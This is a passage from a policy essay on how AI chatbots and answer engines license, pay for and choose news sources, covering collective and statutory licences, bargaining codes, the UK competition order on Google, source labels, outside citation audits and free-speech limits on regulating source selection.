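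All three contribute to the same number of answers, but the review site gets 18 times as much as the newspaper. The rule rewards text that fills an answer, whether or not the information was hard to get. The chatbot could have replaced the review site with another guide to coats, but without the newspaper it might have told 1,000 people the wrong result. A rule could instead pay each source for what an answer would lose without it, but the AI company would have to run every question again with that source removed, which is much harder than counting words and credits.

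A blanket fee helps small publishers in that, like any flat fee, it gives Yahoo no financial reason to prefer a free press release to a member's article. But new members share the same pool, so if a second local newspaper joined and Scout used it as much as the first, each existing member would get about 3% less.

The size of the pool is the larger uncertainty. Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, which analyses publishing businesses, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That looks too high. The estimate relies partly on how models improve with more training data, but experiments suggest that models can learn to read and reason almost as well without newspapers. Spotify pays out an even larger share, but it would have almost nothing to sell without music, while chatbots would still be useful for writing emails and code without news.

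Yahoo's signature is also weak evidence that OpenAI or Google will follow. Yahoo is a publisher too, and it had joined the collective by the time the collective launched in September 2025, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*.

Denmark's press is more united than the ILC could hope for. Its collective, formed in 2021, includes the public broadcaster and is suing OpenAI. The Reuters Institute reports that the collective has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over the snippets they show in results, but not with most of the big AI companies. Since the publishers and negotiator were the same in both cases, the difference is most likely due to European law, which gives publishers a clearer right over search results. Unity therefore seems to help most when a company already accepts that it needs permission.

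### How far competitors can bargain together

Competition law generally forbids competitors, including rival newspapers, from agreeing on prices or organising a boycott. If 500 American newspapers agreed to refuse any offer from OpenAI below a certain price, they would risk a price-fixing case.

A collective licence can be lawful. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that blanket music licences were not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single composer could offer such a licence and composers could still license their songs separately. The ILC also lets its members make their own deals, which probably makes it safer legally but also weakens it, because an AI company can sign deals with the five publishers it wants most and ignore the rest. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill in Congress that never passed, would have let American publishers bargain jointly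 with platforms for a limited time.

Trade associations can instead negotiate a template contract. The News/Media Alliance worked out legal terms with Bria, an AI start-up, and each member decides whether to sign. The Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, told Digiday that this saves both sides many meetings. A small newspaper gets a contract it could not have afforded to negotiate itself, but it gains no power to hold out for a higher price.

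The SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) coalition writes shared rules and technical tools. It doesn't sell licences, and its members make their own deals. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded it in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist*, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026).

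SPUR's first standard gives AI companies a way to record each time their systems retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or display it, and to send those records to the publisher. In the invented example, the newspaper would learn that Scout had used its vote count 1,000 times, even though readers saw no credit, which would make payment per answer easier to check. But the AI company would still compile the records, and a company that says it owes publishers nothing has little reason to give them an itemised list while they are suing it.

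### Royalties set by law

A statutory licence lets anyone who pays a set fee use a work, whether or not the owner agrees. In 1909 the US Congress created one for music because it feared that the Aeolian Company, a maker of player pianos, would gain a monopoly through exclusive contracts with music publishers. Once a song had been mechanically recorded, anyone could make their own mechanical recording of it for two cents a copy.

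A study for the European Parliament similarly argues for AI royalties set by law, to remedy the selective deals that voluntary licensing produces. These royalties would give every developer the same access and pay creators whom no AI company would negotiate with.

In December 2025, a committee under India's commerce ministry proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they can lawfully access, and would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it. A separate government-appointed committee would set the rate. The newspaper would receive money for the use of its archive in training, but the proposal doesn't settle what an answer engine owes for using last night's tram report.

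The rate for a statutory licence is hard to set well and may be harder to change. The American rate for songs stayed at two cents for nearly seventy years, until 1978, despite inflation. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a legal guide, warns that mandatory terms could also hold back technology and markets because they are less flexible than negotiated ones. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) describes statutory licences as "generally disfavored".

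Dividing the money may be even harder than setting the rate. A trained model contains no record of which article a fact came from, so the central body would need a substitute, such as the number of words or articles each publisher contributed. That would favor publishers that produce the most text, and the Pravda propaganda network published 720 times as many articles in 2024 as a newspaper that publishes 5,000 a year. To avoid paying propagandists more than reporters, the body would have to decide who counts as a genuine publisher. If the government appointed the body's members, it would gain influence over which publishers get paid.

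Under the Indian proposal, publishers would also lose the right to refuse a licence. A broadcaster that objected to chatbots garbling its reports would have to keep supplying those reports if the licence covered retrieval. Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, by contrast, favours strong copyright, disclosure of what developers train on, and voluntary licences. That approach would protect the BBC's ability to stay out of ChatGPT but would do little for a newspaper whose work nobody has offered to license.

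*Google AI Overviews and AI Mode* (White, 2026) lists an October *Guardian* report that experts thought AI copyright changes in Australia could breach the constitution. The constitution requires "just terms" when federal law acquires property, so a compulsory licence with a very low royalty could be challenged.

An extended collective licence is a compromise that Nordic countries have long used for purposes such as broadcasting. A representative body negotiates the terms, and the licence also covers publishers outside the body, such as a small newspaper, unless they opt out. An AI company would be bound by a licence only if it agreed to one, and in Denmark most of the big AI companies haven't.

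### Bargaining codes

A bargaining code makes a platform negotiate with publishers and sends them to arbitration if they can't agree. Under Australia's 2021 law, the arbitrator normally has to pick one side's final offer. This gives both sides a reason to be moderate, since the arbitrator might reject an extreme offer. If a publisher demands $5 million and the platform offers $1 million rather than nothing, the publisher might get only $1 million.

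Australia's government never applied the code to any platform, but the threat of it led Google and Meta to sign deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year. Large publishers did best. Meta refused to make deals with the public broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals.

Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining with each publisher.

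The Canadian scheme divides Google's money among outlets mainly by how much work their journalists do. Suppose the newspaper in the invented example employs 10 full-time journalists, the agency 40 and the review site 20. Dividing the same $14,000 in proportion to headcount would give them $2,000, $8,000 and $4,000. The newspaper would get four times as much as under the rule based on use, because a headcount rule funds reporting even if no chatbot displays it, including reporting that nobody wants to read.

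Dropping news would be harder for an answer engine than it was for Facebook. People open Facebook mainly for other things, but a chatbot that couldn't discuss a Canadian election would lose users to one that could. In 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but it stayed and signed deals with news publishers.

But an AI company could stop using newspapers and still cover the same subjects. It could take the tram vote from the council's website, or an election result from a foreign agency, because facts are free to use. ChatGPT has already operated without the BBC's content. The threat to withdraw is therefore strong against one publisher but weaker against a whole country's press. If a company did withdraw, readers would get answers that relied more on official statements, which is the opposite of what a bargaining code is meant to achieve.

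In December 2024, Australia proposed charging large platforms whether or not they carry news, and reducing the charge if they pay publishers. A platform could then no longer avoid the cost by removing news. A similar charge on AI companies would remove their financial reason for avoiding licensed reporting.

### Competition orders

Competition regulators can act against one powerful company without rewriting copyright law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, issued an order on publishers' content on June 3, 2026. The order requires Google to give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in its AI features, such as the click data Google added to Search Console that week. Most of the order was due to take effect on December 3, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

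By early March 2027, Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages and sections from its AI answers in search. The current setting applies to a whole site. The new controls would let the newspaper offer its council reports to AI Overviews and keep its investigations out. Google objected that page-level controls would require costly repeated crawling, but the CMA saw no evidence of this.

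The order also covers training, including fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model to a task). It doesn't require Google to remove what a model has already learned from a page. Google can also still use open datasets that contain pages whose publishers have opted out. The CMA reasoned that such datasets are available to everyone, but the exception weakens publishers' right to refuse.

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls but less proportionate. It also declined to require separate controls for training and retrieval in Google's other AI products, such as Gemini. Google had argued that publishers would "free-ride" by staying in live answers for the traffic while refusing to let their content train the models.

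The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews had become so prominent that publishers might feel unable to opt out, and asked it to speed up work on payment terms. Davies and Cohen, the competition researchers who doubted that an opt-out gives publishers a real choice, proposed mandatory licensing. They argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined European publishers' existing right to refuse or charge.

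The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google, though they won't help much when Google can replace a local report with another site's version. It plans to monitor how many publishers use the controls and what deals follow and, if needed, to work on "a fair exchange of value". If few publishers opt out and few new deals follow, the CMA will have good reason to consider payment terms.

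The order could also help Google's competitors, because the CMA expects it to make access to publishers' content more equal. But the order binds only Google. One respondent objected that Google would need effective consent to use publishers' content in live answers, while its rivals would face only ordinary copyright law.

The European Commission opened its own investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. By September 2026, it was asking publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what commercial factors were involved, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). On October 29, five French publishing and online marketing organisations announced a complaint to the Commission about Google's launch of AI Overviews and AI Mode in France that July. They haven't published the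 complaint or any figures for lost traffic, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

The Commission's investigation was still open at the end of October. It could lead to binding changes or to fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue, though a fine would not itself compensate the newspapers.

In August, a press trade association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, following a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). If the authority agrees, French publishers may use competition law to get the payment that the British order leaves for later. In the United States, publishers have less to hope for from competition law because Penske's suit failed.

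### Whether compulsory payment favours the richest AI companies

The US Department of Justice opposes compulsory payment partly because it fears that only the richest developers could afford to train models. The strength of this objection depends on how the law sets the price. Suppose a large AI company earns $20 billion a year and a start-up earns $10 million.

| Payment rule | Large company | Start-up |
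|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $50 million | 0.25% of revenue | 500% of revenue |
| Royalty of 1% of revenue | $200 million | $100,000 |

The flat fee would bankrupt the start-up, while the royalty would cost it about as much as one employee. Leeds makes the same argument for the ILC, whose fee rises with the customer's revenue, which he says "allows for entrants". India's proposal would also link payment to revenue. The objection therefore applies much more to large flat fees, including those in today's private deals, than to compulsory payment in general.

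A revenue royalty still has fixed costs. A start-up would need software to record which content it used and lawyers to understand the rules, although a law could exempt very small companies. Large companies would have more room to argue about which revenue counts. For example, when a Google search page contains both ordinary links and an AI answer, someone would have to decide how much of the page's advertising revenue to attribute to the answer. A developer that gives a model away may earn nothing from it, even if other companies profit.

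Broad fair use would be cheapest for start-ups, at least until publishers closed more pages and sold access at prices only rich companies could afford. In its *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025), Creative Commons accepts that charging crawlers may help websites keep producing content, but warns that doing so too broadly and indiscriminately could also block access to material online.

### More payees or more sources

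Rules on payment mostly affect which pages a chatbot may use, not how its search finds and ranks them. They widen the range of sources when they give chatbots access to material that was closed to them. A newspaper whose pages were already open gets paid but isn't cited more often.

The hypothetical *Herald* would get four times as many citations if it joined a collective and opened its paywalled articles to an answer engine, provided the engine treated them the same as the paper's free articles. Many small publishers are in a different position, because chatbots already cite them without paying.

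| Rule | Who gets money | Likely direct effect on the range of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Members whose text a licensee uses | Wider if members open closed articles, otherwise little change |
| Statutory licence for training | Potentially every rights holder | Little change in live answers |
| Statutory licence for retrieval | Owners whose work the engines use | Wider, because publishers can't refuse |
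| Bargaining code | Large publishers, or many outlets if the law sets a sharing rule | Narrower if an AI company drops news |
| UK order on Google | Nobody directly | Narrower where publishers opt out, unless the opt-out leads to new deals |
| Broad fair use | Nobody, for open pages | Wide at first, then narrower if publishers close their sites |

A statutory licence for retrieval would probably have the largest direct effect on the range of sources in AI answers. In IPPR's test, the BBC appeared often in Google's AI Overviews, where it couldn't easily refuse the use of its content. It never appeared in Gemini or ChatGPT, which it had chosen to refuse. A statutory licence would override that choice, and it still wouldn't require an answer engine to rank a small newspaper above a famous one.

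Payment could widen the range more slowly, by keeping reporters in work. For that purpose, the basis for payment matters more than the number of publishers included. If payment is based on displayed text, most of the money goes to publishers that answer engines already favour. Canada's rule supports a reporter who covers council meetings even in weeks when nobody asks a chatbot about the subjects discussed there.

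## Rules on which sources an answer shows

A law that makes OpenAI pay a newspaper for its reporting doesn't stop ChatGPT from relying on a television station instead. To influence which sources ChatGPT uses, legislators could require AI companies to disclose how they choose sources, let outsiders test the results, or show certain sources in answers. They could also fund a public alternative or give users more control over sources. A rule that specifies more directly which sources answers should show gives more power to whoever selects those sources.

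### Publishing the deals

Because most licences are confidential, outsiders can't check whether any promise better placement. A law could require AI companies to publish the parties to each deal, its dates, whether it covers training or retrieval, and any clause on ranking or display. That would show whether the "priority placement" in OpenAI's leaked 2024 slides became a contract term. The price could stay secret. Publishing it would help small newspapers decide what to ask for, but it would also show AI companies how little their competitors pay.

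An AI company could also favour its partners without promising to, so each company would have to state whether its partners get any advantage beyond the company's access to their text. If the statement were false, a consumer protection agency could act against the company for deception without deciding which newspaper deserved to rank higher.

Labelling licensed sources as advertisements would be misleading for some deals. An advertiser pays to appear, whereas an AI company pays the publisher it licenses, so marking a newspaper's link "Sponsored" would wrongly suggest that the newspaper had bought its place. The label would be fair if a publisher had accepted less money in return for prominence. Suppose OpenAI offers a publisher either $5 million a year with no promise about placement, or $4 million a year with its links always in a large box at the top. A publisher that takes the second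 offer in effect pays $1 million a year for the box. A 2019 EU regulation required search engines to explain how websites could influence their ranking through direct or indirect payment, which arguably includes such a discount.

### What a label would have to contain

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) calls for standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news to show people where answers come from and what shaped them. A useful label for the tram vote might look like this invented example.

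| Item | What the resident would see |
|---|---|
| Basis | Web search at 8:10 this morning |
| Pages | 14 read, 2 cited |
| Payment | OpenAI pays the newspaper but not the television station |
| Missing sources | Two local news sites block ChatGPT |
| Disagreement | The council's website doesn't yet show a vote |

The last two rows would help the resident most, because they give a reason to doubt the answer, which a list of links doesn't. An AI company knows which sites refuse its crawler, so it could fill in the row on missing sources fairly reliably. The row on disagreement would be less reliable, since Schuster and colleagues found that many models give one side's answer when their sources conflict. No label could list the articles from which the model learned a fact in training.

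Probably few readers would use such a label. Many people who get news from chatbots already open the links only rarely. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photo or a matching AI image. Some photos had a credit, and some AI images had a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and people recalled poorly where the picture had come from. The experiment is only suggestive, because the origin of a picture matters less than the origin of a vote count.

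Food labels have a mixed record too. The health advocacy group GHAI (2026) reviewed studies of Nutri-Score, a voluntary grade on the front of food packets, and concluded that it may not effectively change what people buy. *Consumers' Nutrition Literacy Levels Should Factor Into FDA's New Front-of-Package Labeling* (2026) reports research suggesting that labels should be designed around how much shoppers know about nutrition. Similarly, a label saying "OpenAI pays this newspaper" would mean little to someone who has never heard of a content licence.

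But a label can change what companies do even if most people ignore it. After the United States required trans fat on food labels in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, which also helped shoppers who never read the labels. An AI company that had to admit in thousands of answers that local news sites were missing would have a reason to make a deal with them.

Britain would need a new law to set such rules. British law does not even require labels on AI-made content, according to *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, by the law firm RPC. The parliamentary briefing that RPC summarises deals mainly with deepfakes. Labels for AI-made images are also proving hard to design. Starling Lab's *What Should a Nutrition Label for Synthetic Media Say?* (2026) describes "months of experiments and dead ends" in designing one.

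### Repeated tests by outsiders

Someone also has to check what companies disclose. IPPR warns that AI sourcing "can change overnight", so a single audit would soon be out of date. It would be better to put the same questions to ChatGPT's website, its API and competing answer engines every day, and publish each outlet's share of citations. The audit would have to run continuously because outsiders usually learn of a deal only after companies sign it, when it is too late to collect data from before the deal.

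Asking the same questions each week lets the auditor compare results over time, but a company could tune its system to questions it knew. The auditor could keep some of the questions secret and replace a few each month.

Asking more questions is usually better than repeating the same ones. Answers to one question resemble each other, so each repeat adds less information than a new question would. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent answers that a sample is worth:

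independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × similarity)

Similarity ranges from 0, if two answers to the same question are no more alike in whether they cite the newspaper than answers to different questions, to 1, if they always match. Suppose it is 0.3. Asking 200 questions 60 times each gives 12,000 answers, but they estimate how often ChatGPT cites the newspaper overall only as precisely as about 640 independent answers would. Asking 2,000 questions six times each also gives 12,000 answers, but these are as precise as 4,800 independent ones. The difference matters less when the auditor compares the same questions before and after a deal, because each question is then its own baseline.

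The wording of the questions also affects the result. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study from Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, cites research showing that chatbots tend to adopt the assumptions in a question, so asking about a "war" instead of a "conflict" can change how the answer frames the subject. Most earlier studies used a limited set of questions written by researchers. This one instead recorded how 2,009 German chatbot users phrased their own questions when they looked up political topics with an OpenAI model built into a survey. An auditor could base a test on such questions, and the study includes a guide to doing so.

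Outsiders can record the links an answer shows, but to learn why those links appeared, they would need to know which pages the search retrieved and in what order, what text reached the model, and when the system changed. The most direct test of favouritism would be to hide the company's partner records from the ranking system and rerun the same questions. The company would have to cooperate, but it wouldn't have to reveal anyone's conversations, because the auditor would supply the questions. Weekly citation totals by outlet and country would show which sources real users received, also without exposing individual chats.

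The EU's Digital Services Act already grants some of this access. Its access rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask these companies for data that is already public. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism and public debate. Google Search is designated, so its AI Overviews should be covered. ChatGPT's search feature is covered only once the Commission designates it.

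Companies can ask regulators to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets, and they are likely to claim that requests about ranking would do so. Enforcement is also slow. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Giving public-service news a guaranteed place

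British law has long given public-service channels prominent positions in television guides, and the Media Act 2024 extends this to their apps on smart TVs. Germany's broadcasting treaty requires television interfaces to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private channels that contribute especially to diversity. In 2025 Ofcom, the British media regulator, recommended making public-service programmes easier to find on YouTube too, by law if necessary.

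In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt*, a report for Germany's media authorities, Lewandowski (2025) finds that an AI answer can combine more viewpoints than a reader would otherwise see. But studies he reviewed found that publishers lost between 18% and more than 50% of their traffic. If that loss makes varied journalism unaffordable, he expects more of the material AI answers draw on to come from political parties, PR agencies, campaign groups and companies, which can provide it for free.

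His concern is a good argument for protecting journalism, but not for having a regulator choose the sources. The German treaty also has a milder rule. Large "media intermediaries", such as search engines, must disclose their main selection criteria and may not systematically disadvantage journalistic content without good reason. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, since Lewandowski describes AI answers as new texts rather than links to other people's texts.

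Unlike a television menu, an answer written in prose has no positions that a law could assign. A law could require a link to a public-service report below the answer without changing the answer itself. If it instead required the model to use the report, the state's choice of source would affect which claims the chatbot treated as true. British broadcasters must offer their apps to television platforms in return for prominence. A similar duty for AI would force the BBC to supply its content to ChatGPT, which it has so far refused to do.

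Deciding who qualifies is much harder for news sites than for television channels, because there are thousands of sites. German media authorities choose private channels using criteria such as how much news, regional coverage and original production they offer. The European Media Freedom Act instead protects outlets on large platforms by letting them declare that they are editorially independent. A Pravda site could make the same declaration, so someone still has to check whether each declaration is true.

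An outlet's independence can also change quickly. In Li and colleagues' data, Voice of America is classed as government-controlled in 2025 but not in 2022, so a list drawn up in 2022 would still have given it a privileged place in 2025. A prominence duty might change little in Germany, where four of the five systems that Agora tested already cited a public broadcaster most often.

### A public news service

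IPPR also wants public funding for a BBC-led AI news service. People could ignore it, and it wouldn't require ChatGPT to cite anyone. It would start with an advantage on local subjects like the tram vote, because the BBC already funds about 165 reporters at local news organisations who cover councils and share their reports with other outlets.

The service would still need a reliable model, since existing assistants have garbled BBC reports even when they had access to them. It would also need licences from other publishers, or it would have to answer only from BBC reports, making it a narrower source than the chatbots it was meant to improve on. Newspapers might reasonably object to a publicly funded competitor that answers their readers' questions for free.

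Its independence would depend on how the government funded it. British ministers negotiate the BBC's charter, which runs out at the end of 2027, and set the licence fee. A separate budget, fixed for many years and overseen by a body that ministers couldn't dismiss, would make it harder for them to punish an unwelcome answer. It would probably still have a small audience at first, since people would have to leave ChatGPT or Google to use it.

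### Letting users choose

In 2025, Google introduced a Preferred Sources setting that lets people choose outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories. News sites now use buttons on their pages to ask readers to add them. A similar setting in a chatbot would shift some control over sources from the AI company to its users without giving it to the government.

A chatbot is more likely than a list of headlines to only confirm people's existing views. Someone who prefers one newspaper in Top Stories still sees other newspapers' headlines, but the same preference in a chatbot could remove those newspapers' claims from the only text the person reads.

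An AI company could limit this by applying the preference only when several pages support the same fact, and still reporting any serious disagreement. The resident would then get the vote count from a favourite newspaper, but would also learn if the council's website contradicted it. A setting that changes the search would probably work better than an instruction in the chat, since Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect.

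Most people never change their settings, so the company's default would still matter more than users' choices. Letting users choose preferred sources also helps famous newspapers, because people can choose only outlets they know.

### When the government judges truth

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets standards for language models that federal agencies buy. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The requirement on uncertainty is sensible because it discourages a model from treating a claim as true when its sources disagree. But officials must judge whether a model complies, and the order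 gives them only one side's ideas as an example of dogma.

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules with a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo took effect in March 2026 and lapses in December 2027 unless renewed, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Washington Examiner reports that sellers have to measure and disclose political bias in their models (*OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation makes the memo a weak check on bias, but it also keeps officials from grading the answers.

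The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since softened the wording. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to its draft, including its use of the term "unbiased AI principles", Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause mostly drops the term, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. But the government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

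The clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. A day later, the Pentagon issued templates for writing the original principles into its own contracts and told its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory.

None of these rules requires a model to cite particular newspapers, and a government is free to decide what it buys. The indirect danger is that a company that sells one model to both federal agencies and the public may adjust it for everyone to keep its federal contract. Nobody appears to have measured whether the order has changed any chatbot's answers or sources.

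### The dispute over NewsGuard

The US government has put more direct pressure on NewsGuard, the company that tested how chatbots handle Pravda's claims. NewsGuard also rates news sites for reliability, and advertising agencies have used such ratings to decide where to place advertisements. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded records of its methods, journalistic materials and communications. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical, and it sued the FTC in February 2026. The FTC denies that its demand was retaliation.

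An agreement between competing companies to boycott an outlet could break competition law, so the FTC had a possible reason to investigate, but its remedy goes much further than banning such agreements. The commission dropped its demand in April 2026 because it had settled with three advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing advertisers' money based on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. An earlier merger condition had effectively stopped another group, Omnicom, from using NewsGuard.

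A judge refused to block the FTC because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. It argues that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about the harm at a hearing on October 6. The lawyer told them that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

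Courts have been readier to intervene in other cases. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, left in place an order blocking a similar FTC demand. The vote was 2–1, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside antisemitic posts. In November 2026, a federal judge halted an early review of the ABC network's broadcast licences, finding evidence that Brendan Carr, head of the Federal Communications Commission, had acted at Trump's behest (Common Dreams, *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets*, 2026).

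AI companies face the same risk, because an answer engine that ranks sources by reliability makes the kind of judgement that NewsGuard sells. Carr had already accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" when he wrote to technology companies in 2024. An AI company could avoid this risk by quietly ranking outlets with poor records no lower than others.

### Free speech limits on choosing sources by law

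American courts would probably overturn a law that dictated which newspapers chatbots use. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it wrote that a government may not interfere with how platforms select and arrange other people's posts just to achieve a better balance of views. A New York judge applied similar reasoning in 2014, when he dismissed a suit by democracy activists whose writings the Chinese search engine Baidu had left out of its search results.

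In the main precedent on the other side, from the 1990s, the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a duty on cable companies to carry local television stations. Cable companies controlled the wire into the home, whereas a chatbot user can open another website. A rule favouring "reliable" news would also depend on content, which the cable duty did not. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects text that a model writes. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

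Disclosure laws are more likely to survive a court challenge if they ask for plain facts, such as a list of licensing deals. A requirement to explain how a company defines misinformation might not survive, since an appeals court in 2024 blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled such categories.

### Checking companies without choosing for them

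A useful test for these rules is whether an agency could enforce them without deciding which newspaper is reliable or which claim is true. Rules that require companies to publish their licensing deals, label paid placement or give researchers access to data pass this test. If an AI company says it doesn't favour partners and an audit shows it does, the agency only has to compare the company's statement with the audit. A required link below the answer is harder to justify, because someone has to choose the outlet. Rules that make a model use particular sources, or that test its answers for ideology, fail outright.

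Disclosure and audits wouldn't by themselves get the local newspaper into the answer about the tram. They would let its editor prove that the system found the report but left it out, and give journalists, competitors and customers evidence to act on. The gain is modest, but disclosure and audits are less dangerous than an official list of good sources, which the next government could rewrite.

Even a power to collect records can be abused. NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages before it went to court, and the agency's staff still wanted more. An agency free to demand any record from any company could use an audit to punish OpenAI for citing newspapers that the president dislikes. A disclosure law should therefore specify in advance which data companies must provide, apply equally to every answer engine above a certain size, and send the detailed records to independent researchers.
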